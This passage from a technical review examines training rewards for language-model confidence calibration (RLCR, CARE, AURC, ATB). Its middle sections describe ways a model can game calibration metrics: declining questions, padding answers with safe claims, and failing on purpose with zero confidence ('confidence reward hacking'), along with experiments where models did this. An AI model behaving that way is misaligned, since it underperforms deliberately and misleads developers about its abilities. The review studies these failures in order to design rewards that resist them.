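The limit also requires many test questions. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers suggested by users and measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the original model alone ran from 0.075 to 0.126. Sahoo estimates that detecting a change of 0.006 would take about 5,000 to 10,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, a tolerance much smaller than the interval's width of about 0.05 would often reject a model by chance or miss a real decline. The developer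 would also have to repeat the test at every checkpoint.

### Rewards for ranking answers

Other measures of a whole set of answers test whether a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. This matters in selective prediction, where a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those questions. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Giving every answer the same confidence does not improve the AURC, because it does not rank right answers above wrong ones.

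Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, turn AURC into a reward. They pool 1,536 rollouts from different questions and rank them by confidence. In a pool of *N* answers, the answer with rank *k*, counting up from the least confident, has the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-k+1}.$$

The reward is +α if the answer is right and −α if it is wrong. With eight answers, the weight α runs from 0.125 for the least confident to 2.72 for the most confident. GRPO then compares the rollouts for each question as usual. The rewards don't cancel in this comparison, because rollouts with different ranks or outcomes have different rewards.

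Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is (2*p* − 1)α, so, as with the absolute penalty, the best report is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when it is below. The total reward of the pool is highest when the model ranks the answers by their probability of being right, but each rollout's own reward leaves out its effect on the answers it pushes down the ranking. A shared bonus has the opposite problem because it credits each rollout with everything the others do.

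Luo and colleagues compared the method with RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The last two columns cover only cases where all three models were right or all three were wrong.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
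| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| AURC reward | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.89 | 0.52 |

RLCR had by far the lowest ECE, but gave right and wrong answers almost the same confidence. The AURC reward separated them much better, while leaving the model poorly calibrated. Smaller pools made little difference on HotpotQA, but on other kinds of question, reducing the pool from 1,536 rollouts to 512 raised AURC from 0.41 to 0.48.

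Rodriguez and Rohrbach got a different result when they adapted the AURC reward to their own training setup, where RLCR had the lower AURC on both HotpotQA and mathematics. They propose a reward called CARE. For a tolerated error rate, such as 5 percent, they find the confidence threshold τ that lets the model answer the most questions within that rate. An answer with confidence *r* above the threshold gets +(*r* − τ)² if it is right and −(*r* − τ)² if it is wrong. Below the threshold, the signs are reversed. The full reward is the sum over seven tolerated error rates from 0 to 25 percent.

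At a fixed threshold, the expected reward is again highest for reporting 1 if the answer is probably right and 0 if it is probably wrong. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the best report is 1, even when the tolerated error rate is 5 percent. But CARE also includes a small Brier penalty and two rewards for using varied confidence values, which counteract the incentive to report 0 or 1.

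Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with CARE could answer 42.4 percent of questions with an error rate of at most 5 percent. A model trained with RLCR could answer 0.8 percent. Part of this gap comes from the CARE model's use of more distinct confidence values. If a model gives a third of its answers a confidence of exactly 0.9, any threshold will include or exclude all of them together. Training without the threshold rewards, but with the Brier penalty and the rewards for variety, still allowed the model to answer 16.3 percent of questions within the same error limit.

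The size of the pool made a large difference.

| Rollouts in the pool | Source | Coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | one question | 0.0% |
| 384 | 12 questions | 42.4% |
| 2,304 | 72 questions | 28.7% |
| 5,000 | current and earlier batches | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | current and earlier batches | 0.0% |

Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that 32 rollouts are too few for a stable threshold. They attribute the failure of the largest pools to old answers, which came from earlier versions of the model and no longer reflect what it knows. So a developer who wants a larger sample for a set-wide reward has to generate more new answers for every update.

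## Lowering calibration error by changing which answers are scored

ECE can also fall when the reports stay the same and the answers change. A developer can lower it by adding questions to a test, and a model can lower it by declining some questions, writing extra claims or answering wrongly on purpose. None of this requires the model to know more about which of its answers are right.

| Method | What has to be under control | Evidence |
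|---|---|---|
| Adding easy questions | the questions | calculation |
| Adding safe claims to a long answer | the length and content of the response | calculation; one team looked for signs of it and found none |
| Declining to answer | whether to answer | calculation and one suggestive training run |
| Cancelling errors between groups | the mix of questions | calculation |
| Answering wrongly on purpose | the answer | calculation and training experiments |

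### Adding easy questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 0.8 every time and gets 60 right. The imbalance is +20, so ECE is 20/100, or 0.20. The developer then adds 300 easy questions, on which the model reports 0.99 and is right 99 percent of the time. These add nothing to the imbalance, so ECE falls to 20/400, or 0.05, even though the model is as overconfident on the original questions as before.

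The average Brier score falls too, from 0.28 to 0.077. Honest reports still have the best expected score on each of the 400 questions, but that score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for an answer that is 99 percent certain. Averages of a proper score over different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. Most of the fall here comes from the uncertainty term, which drops from 0.24 to 0.096.

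The Brier score depends on which questions the developer adds. If the extra 300 were coin tosses, honestly reported at 0.5, and half came up heads, ECE would again be 0.05, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.258.

Existing benchmarks differ enough for this to matter. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before further training, measuring its confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. ECE was 0.295 on HotpotQA, where the model got 19 percent right, and 0.077 on TriviaQA, where it got 67 percent right. A test with three TriviaQA questions for every HotpotQA question would have an ECE of at most about 0.13, the weighted average of the two, and less if overconfidence on one benchmark cancelled underconfidence on the other.

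In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the questions, so the model can't lower its calibration error by changing which answers are scored. The risk arises mainly when comparing ECE figures from different tests, or from one test whose questions have changed.

### Adding safe claims to a long answer

A model that writes paragraphs has more control over what is scored. If a developer scores every claim separately, the model's answer determines how many claims there are and how risky they are, even though the question is fixed.

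Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The confidence reward is based on the logarithmic score, averaged over the sentences. Suppose a response has four sentences, each with a 60 percent chance of being true and an honest report of 0.6. The average expected penalty is 0.67. Adding four obviously true sentences, reported with full confidence, would halve the average penalty to 0.34.

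Using the total instead of the average doesn't remove the incentive to change the length. If the developer adds up the penalties, the shortest response has the lowest total. If the developer adds up rewards of the form *y* − (*r* − *y*)², every extra sentence with an honest report has an expected reward of *p*², so longer responses have a higher expected total.

Pooling claims from different questions also lets a model change each question's weight by varying how many claims it makes. Suppose a model is calibrated on a question about a familiar topic and overconfident by 0.2 on one about an obscure topic. ECE is 0.10 if the model makes ten claims on each, but 0.029 if it makes 30 on the familiar topic and five on the obscure one.

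Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that training had changed the text in this way and found none. On questions about people, places and things from real chatbot conversations, the average response had 134 words before training with GRPO and 131 after. The average factuality score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. If the model had replaced many risky claims with safe ones, factuality should have risen more.

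They also tested the models on fixed text, where a model chooses only its confidence. On the same kind of question, a version of ECE that allows for partly true sentences was 0.152 after supervised training and 0.025 after GRPO. The GRPO model's error was higher, at 0.082, when it wrote its own text. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from choosing easier claims.

### Declining to answer

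If the developer leaves refusals out of the calculation, a model can lower ECE by declining questions where its confidence is poorly calibrated. The model doesn't have to detect the poor calibration, because training only has to make refusals more common on the kinds of question where they have led to higher rewards.

The questions a model can decline to lower its ECE may be the ones it is best at. In the set of twenty answers from the first section, the two upper bins had the largest imbalances and held twelve answers. If the model declined those twelve questions, ECE would fall from 0.14 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.113. But eight of the twelve answers were right, so accuracy would fall from 50 percent on all twenty questions to 25 percent on the remaining eight. A user would usually want the model to decline those eight instead.

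Counting refusals doesn't necessarily discourage them. Suppose a refusal gets a reward of 0 and an answer gets only a Brier penalty. An honest answer with confidence *p* then has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0, so the model never loses by refusing. The same is true if the developer counts a refusal as a wrong answer and the model gives it a confidence of 0.

Yu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with Rewarding Doubt, a method that rewards only the stated confidence, using a logarithmic score. The model then refused to answer 34.5 percent of HotpotQA questions and 27.6 percent of those in NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions. The researchers counted every refusal as wrong. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 19 percent, compared with 42 percent for the original model.

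The trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.099. If all its refusals had a confidence of 0, they added nothing to the error, and ECE on the questions it answered was about 0.15. The reward would explain the refusals, but the method's own prompt may also have contributed.

### Cancelling errors between groups

Suppose a model reports 0.7 on two kinds of question and is right 90 percent of the time on one and 50 percent on the other. Every report is off by 0.2 from the model's accuracy on that kind of question, but the measured calibration error depends on the proportion of each kind among the scored answers.

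| Share of questions from the 90 percent group | Overall accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.274 | 0.234 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.146 | 0.106 |

With equal groups, the model's reports are the same as under base-rate reporting, but here someone can adjust the mix of questions to match the reports rather than adjusting the reports. For every mix, the Brier score is 0.04 worse than it would be with honest reports. Judged by Brier score alone, though, the last mix looks best because it has the most easy questions.

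Cancellation can lower ECE faster than padding. If the model has answered 100 questions from the harder group, the imbalance is +20 and ECE is 0.20. Adding 100 questions on which it is perfectly calibrated halves ECE, while adding 100 from the easier group brings it to zero. But cancellation requires the added answers to fall in the same bin as the overconfident ones, while padding works with answers in any bin.

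The developer normally controls the mix of scored answers, and a test built from several sources could balance by accident. A model could also change the mix by declining some questions or making more claims about certain topics.

A model can even eliminate calibration error on a fixed set of questions by giving wrong answers on purpose. If it reports 0.7 on 100 questions and gets 90 right, it is underconfident and its ECE is 0.20. If it replaces 20 of the right answers with wrong ones, 70 are right and ECE falls to zero. The Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.21, so a Brier penalty would discourage this, but only because the model still reports 0.7 on the answers it made wrong.

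### Answering wrongly on purpose

A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible. A model that answered every question this way would have no calibration error but would be useless. Every model trained to state its confidence can use this method, because it requires control only over the answer and the stated confidence.

Under a Brier penalty alone, failing deliberately scores at least as well as an honest attempt on every question. Tan and colleagues call this exploit confidence reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to reward correct answers, but the reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, and they worked out when it is.

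Let *f*(*r*) be the reward for a right answer with report *r*, and *g*(*r*) the reward for a wrong one. If a model does its best, has a probability *p* of being right and reports *p*, its expected reward is

$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1 - p)\,g(p).$$

Suppose *V* is higher at some probability *q* below *p*. The model can then make a real attempt with probability *q*/*p*, write gibberish otherwise, and report *q*. It is right with probability *q*, so its report is honest, and its expected reward is *V*(*q*). A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because it ensures only that the model reports its actual chance of success, however low the model has made it.

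Tan and colleagues proved that honest best effort is always an optimal strategy exactly when three conditions hold, assuming that *f* and *g* are smooth:

1. The rewards satisfy *f*′(*r*)/(*r* − 1) = *g*′(*r*)/*r* for every *r* between 0 and 1.
2. This common value is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
3. As the report approaches 0, a right answer is worth at least as much as a wrong one.

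The first two conditions make honest reports optimal. The third removes the incentive to fail. To see why, differentiate *V*:

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \bigl[\,p\,f'(p) + (1 - p)\,g'(p)\,\bigr].$$

The first condition makes the bracket zero, so the benefit of being slightly more likely to be right is *f* − *g*. By the second condition, this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it isn't negative at a confidence of 0, it isn't negative anywhere. If the common value in the first condition is always strictly negative, honest best effort is the only optimal strategy.

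### How large the Brier penalty can be

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus *k* times the Brier score. Then

$$f(r) - g(r) = 1 - k + 2kr.$$

At a confidence of 0 this is 1 − *k*, so the weight *k* can be at most 1. RLCR uses *k* = 1. Damani and colleagues had already derived the limit for rewards of this form, and Tan and colleagues extended the theory to rewards where the bonus for being right varies with confidence.

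The table gives the expected reward for an honest best effort. Deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier, weight 1 | Correctness minus Brier, weight 2 | Correctness plus log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
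| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 2, a model whose chance of success is *p* has an expected reward of 2*p*² − *p*, so failing on purpose is better whenever *p* is below one half. The reward falls as *p* rises from 0 to 0.25, then rises. A model with a chance of 0.4 would therefore get a higher reward by improving slightly, but an even higher one by failing on purpose.

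With a weight of 1, the expected reward is *p*², which is never negative, so trying is always at least as good as failing deliberately or refusing for a reward of 0.

A logarithmic score fails the third condition at any positive weight because it penalises a right answer without limit as its confidence approaches 0. With a weight of 1, failing on purpose is better than trying when the chance of success is below about 0.65. With a weight of about 0.19, a right answer gets a lower reward than a wrong one only at a confidence below 1/203. The models in the experiments couldn't express a confidence below 1/202, so this reward was safe in practice.

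Tan and colleagues also describe the safe rewards using a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least *t*. Suppose the model takes this quiz for many values of *t* at once and answers whenever its stated confidence is at least *t*. Any weighting of the thresholds gives a reward that satisfies the three conditions, and every such reward has this form, apart from constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones. For example, a weight of 2(1 − *t*) on each threshold gives RLCR's reward. At a confidence of 0, the model refuses every quiz, so deliberate failure earns nothing.

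### Deliberate failure in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards for 500 steps, with eight rollouts per question. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. HotpotQA gives the model ten passages with each question, two of them relevant. In a modified version, the researchers removed two irrelevant passages from easy questions and both relevant passages from hard ones. The table shows accuracy after training, and the last two rows are for the rewards that should be safe.

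| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
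| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

When trained with the Brier penalty alone or a logarithmic score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. By the end of training with exploitable rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell more on harder questions. Compared with the model trained only for correctness, the model trained with a Brier weight of 2 got 16 percent fewer easy questions right, 45 percent fewer medium ones and 54 percent fewer hard ones. The theory predicts this, since giving up is better only on questions the model would probably get wrong. With the larger log weight, the differences were 68, 85 and 90 percent.

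Damani and colleagues had earlier tried exploitable rewards and found no clear evidence of this behaviour on practical datasets. It did not always appear in these experiments either. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, so with a weight of 2 it would have done better by giving up, but its accuracy was almost the same as after training for correctness alone.

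Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears. In their results, it was severe on the two datasets where the model trained for correctness got less than half the questions right, and mild or absent on the two where it got about two thirds right. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy problems. This may be because the model learns to give up in general if that is better on most questions, instead of weighing each question separately, but the experiments don't test this.

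Accuracy can fall without deliberate failure. One of the safe rewards gives *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. On easy DeepMath problems, training with it produced 33.1 percent accuracy, compared with 53.1 percent when only correctness was rewarded. This reward never favours failure, but when confidence is low, a right answer earns hardly more than a wrong one, so the incentive to improve may have been too weak.

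Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence, and models trained with them were generally more overconfident. The exception was a run with Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, in which many responses were badly formatted.

### A reward that pushes away from the only right answer

A calibration reward can also discourage right answers when the model never states its confidence. Yu and colleagues measure a model's confidence by how many of its sampled answers to the same question have the same meaning. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model so that this agreement indicates whether its answers are right.

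Let $\hat p_j$ be the share of the other rollouts in the group that agree with rollout *j*. The calibration reward is

$$R_{\text{cal},j} = y_j\,\hat p_j + (1 - y_j)(1 - \hat p_j).$$

A right answer gets a higher reward if the others agree with it, and a wrong answer gets a higher reward if they disagree. Suppose a group of eight has one right answer and seven different wrong ones. The right answer agrees with none of the others, so its reward is 0, while each wrong answer has a reward of 1. If this were the whole reward, GRPO would give the right answer an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong answer +0.38, so training would make the only right answer less likely.

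The group was already calibrated. When all eight answers differ, the confidence calculated from their entropy is 1/8, and the accuracy is also 1/8. Losing the right answer would worsen both calibration and accuracy.

Yu and colleagues proved that their calibration reward doesn't directly encourage correctness. When they trained Llama with this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 0.19 to about 0.03 within 2,000 training examples. AUROC varied between 0.84 and 0.99, but these figures aren't very informative because the model answered so few questions correctly.

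The full method adds a correctness reward of 1 for each right answer and multiplies the calibration reward by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Accuracy then rose to 0.27, and ECE was 0.098. Training with the correctness reward alone gave an accuracy of 0.31 and an ECE of 0.257.

However, the published weights don't fully remove the problem. In the group with one right answer, that answer gets a total reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets a total reward equal to the weight. Once the weight passes 1, halfway through training, the wrong answers get the higher reward. At the final weight of 1.2, this also happens in a group with two right answers that agree and six different wrong ones, where each right answer gets 1.17 and each wrong answer gets 1.20. This follows from the formula, but the experiments don't show how much of the lost accuracy it explains. Keeping the weight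 below 1 would ensure that every right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong answer in its group.

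## Rewards that do pay for honest reports

A developer can fix the incentives by scoring each report with a proper scoring rule instead of using ECE as the reward. Another option is to keep a single error for the whole set of reports but change its formula so that honest reports have the lowest expected error.

### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved two properties of the RLCR reward, *y* − (*r* − *y*)². For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the report equals the answer's chance of being right. When reports are honest, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. This second property requires the limit on the Brier penalty from the previous section. Neither property depends on the other answers in the batch, so even if a model's earlier reports were too high, its best report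 for the next answer is still the honest one.

They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA training questions came with both relevant passages, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often lacked information it needed. After answering, each model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

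The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant passages and averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
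| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model learned less about individual HotpotQA answers than the fall in ECE suggests. Its Brier score was 0.21, and it could have scored 0.235 by reporting its overall accuracy, 62.1 percent, as its confidence in every answer.

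On mathematics, the classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Brief supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well, but reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9 to 43.8 percent.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34.

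The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. After RLCR on HotpotQA, average ECE on six other datasets was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.40 before training. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. At most one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

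### A logarithmic reward for confidence alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, reward the model with ln *r* for a right answer and ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. The model answers first, then reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence report. Since ln 0 is infinitely negative, they replace the two extreme reports with values slightly inside the range.

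The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Compared with an honest report of 0.6, a report of 0.9 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09, and a report of 0.99 worsens it by 0.15. The same two reports worsen the expected logarithmic score by 0.31 and 1.18.

An unbounded score would directly encourage deliberate failure, but holding the answer fixed prevents this. Yu and colleagues found refusals after training Mistral-7B with this method, but those refusals are hard to attribute to the reward unless their version also trained the answers.

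The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on TriviaQA. Its training did not include MedQA or CommonsenseQA, which are sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

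Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1 percent. After training, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the internal states of Llama-3-8B. Its ECE on TriviaQA was slightly lower, at 0.019, but it transferred worse to MedQA, where its ECE was 0.210.

### How GRPO can undo a proper reward

A proper reward can still produce dishonest reports if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". Their model was a simple table that learned which of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, to give for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score.

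With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it, and its ECE was 0.239. Subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation gave an ECE of 0.002.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without dividing by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by it either, also gave good calibration. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline, while RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others in its group. Accuracy was nearly the same with all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

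The distortion arises because every rollout in a group predicts the same event. Suppose the event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and a group contains two reports, 0.7 and 0.9. With a Brier reward, the exaggerated report has the following advantage.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | Advantage of 0.9, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
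| happens | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| does not happen | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |

If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the expected advantage of reporting 0.9 is −0.02, so training favours the honest report. If it also divides by the spread of rewards in each group, the expected advantage is +0.4, so training favours the exaggeration. Overconfidence brings a large penalty in the rare groups where the event does not happen, but those groups also have the largest spread, so the division shrinks the penalty.

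The same thing happens in larger groups when the reports are close together. Within a narrow range, a smooth reward is nearly a straight line. It slopes up if the event happens and down if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the steepness of the line and leaves only its direction, so the expected advantage is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,A \approx (2p - 1)\,\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

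where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reports in the group. This is the incentive of the absolute penalty, which pushes reports to 0 or 1. Bereket and Leskovec found that the distortion is small when reports are spread over the whole range and grows as they concentrate, so overconfidence reinforces itself. They calculated similar distortions for a Brier reward but did not train a model with one.

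When a model reports confidence in its own answers, the rollouts in a group can have different outcomes, but the division can still push reports towards 1 on easy questions. If the model solves a question 90 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups of eight contain only right answers. The rewards in those groups differ only because the reports differ, and the division turns even tiny differences into large advantages for the highest reports. In groups with a mistake, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so the division does not magnify the effect of the reports in the same way. By the same reasoning, the division pushes reports towards 0 on hard questions.

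This may help explain why Ma and colleagues, and later Ni and colleagues, found such extreme reports after RLCR training, if their runs kept the division. Damani and colleagues removed the division in their own runs.

The choice of algorithm also mattered in Hathidara's WebShop experiment with recorded attempts, where all eight rollouts in a group shared one outcome, as in the simulated questions above. AUROC was 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs with GRPO, and 0.801 and 0.876 with RLOO. The experiment rewarded ranking successes above failures, so it is only indirect evidence about proper scoring rules.

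### Reports the model never tries

As noted earlier, a model learns only from the reports it samples, even with a proper reward and no division. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) derives the size of the effect. Suppose a model chooses report *i* with probability $\pi_i$, and let $u_i$ be the expected reward for that report and *J* the average reward over all reports. The gradient for choosing report *i* more often is then

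$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

For example, suppose a model is right half the time but reports 0.9 in 99 percent of its rollouts and 0.5 in the other 1 percent. The honest report, 0.5, has a better expected Brier score, 0.25 compared with 0.41, but its gradient is only 0.0016. If the model used the two reports equally often, the gradient would be 0.04, 25 times larger. With eight rollouts per question, 92 percent of groups would contain no report of 0.5.

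The paper's remedy, called CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own outcome, the same mixture as in DCPO.
2. The developer selects equal numbers of answers for each target value. Without this step, 61 percent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
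3. The model learns to state the target confidence for every answer, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers.

This training teaches the model to use a wide range of reports, which reinforcement learning can then adjust. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
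|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The combination was best on all four measures. Starting with CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other confidence rewards the researchers tested. RLCR alone still improved AUROC on these benchmarks, so a narrow range of reports seems to slow learning without stopping it.

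### Why the size of a bin matters

The second repair starts from a version of binned ECE that squares the gaps. If $B_b$ is the imbalance of bin *b* and $n_b$ the number of answers in it, the squared error is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\frac{B_b}{n_b}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \frac{B_b^2}{n_b}.$$

This error is not truthful, and the reason is the division by $n_b$. Suppose every report is the true probability $p_i$. The imbalance of a bin is then zero on average, and its expected square is the variance of the number of right answers in the bin. If the outcomes are independent, their variances add:

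$$\mathbb{E}\,B_b^2 = \sum_{i \in b} p_i(1 - p_i).$$

Dividing by $n_b$ turns this sum into an average, so a bin with 10 answers adds about as much expected error as a bin with 1,000. An honest forecaster whose reports fall into ten bins has up to ten times the expected error of one whose reports all fall into the same bin.

Hartline and colleagues remove the division by bin size and divide the total by *N*² instead. The expected error of any set of reports is then

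$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b B_b^2\right] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_b\Bigl(\sum_{i \in b}(r_i - p_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i).$$

The second term is the same for every choice of reports and bins. The first is never negative and is zero for honest reports. A forecaster can still change the bins by changing the reports, but no longer gains by doing so. The proof allows any rule for forming bins from the reports, including a random one, as long as the rule doesn't use the outcomes.

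In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, reporting 0.5 for both halved the expected ECE. Under the new formula, the honest reports and the constant ones both have an expected error of 0.094, so reporting the average brings no benefit.

Another solution is to put the same number of answers in every bin. Dividing by bin size then has the same effect on each one, and the ordinary squared error becomes truthful.

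### The averaged two-bin error

A truthful error also has to detect miscalibration. With one bin for the whole range, the formula above would be truthful but would let overconfidence at one end cancel underconfidence at the other. Hartline and colleagues use two bins with a random boundary *q*, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and average over all boundaries. They call the result the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB):

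$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,r_i < q}(r_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{i:\,r_i \ge q}(r_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2\right].$$

Suppose half the reports are 0.2, for events that happen 40 percent of the time, and the other half are 0.8, for events that happen 60 percent of the time. With a single bin, the errors cancel. But 60 percent of possible boundaries fall between 0.2 and 0.8 and separate the two groups, so ATB is about 0.012 in a large set of reports.

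For the twenty answers in the first section, ATB is 0.0080. Replacing every report with the average of 0.6 raises ATB to 0.0100, whereas the same change lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.10. ATB values look small because the formula squares the errors. If every original report were the true probability, the expected ATB would still be 0.0070 by chance, so these twenty answers are only weak evidence of miscalibration.

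Small changes in the reports cause only small changes in ATB. In an earlier example, moving two reports from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 raised ECE from 0 to 0.499. The same move raises ATB to only 0.00025, since few boundaries fall in such a narrow gap.

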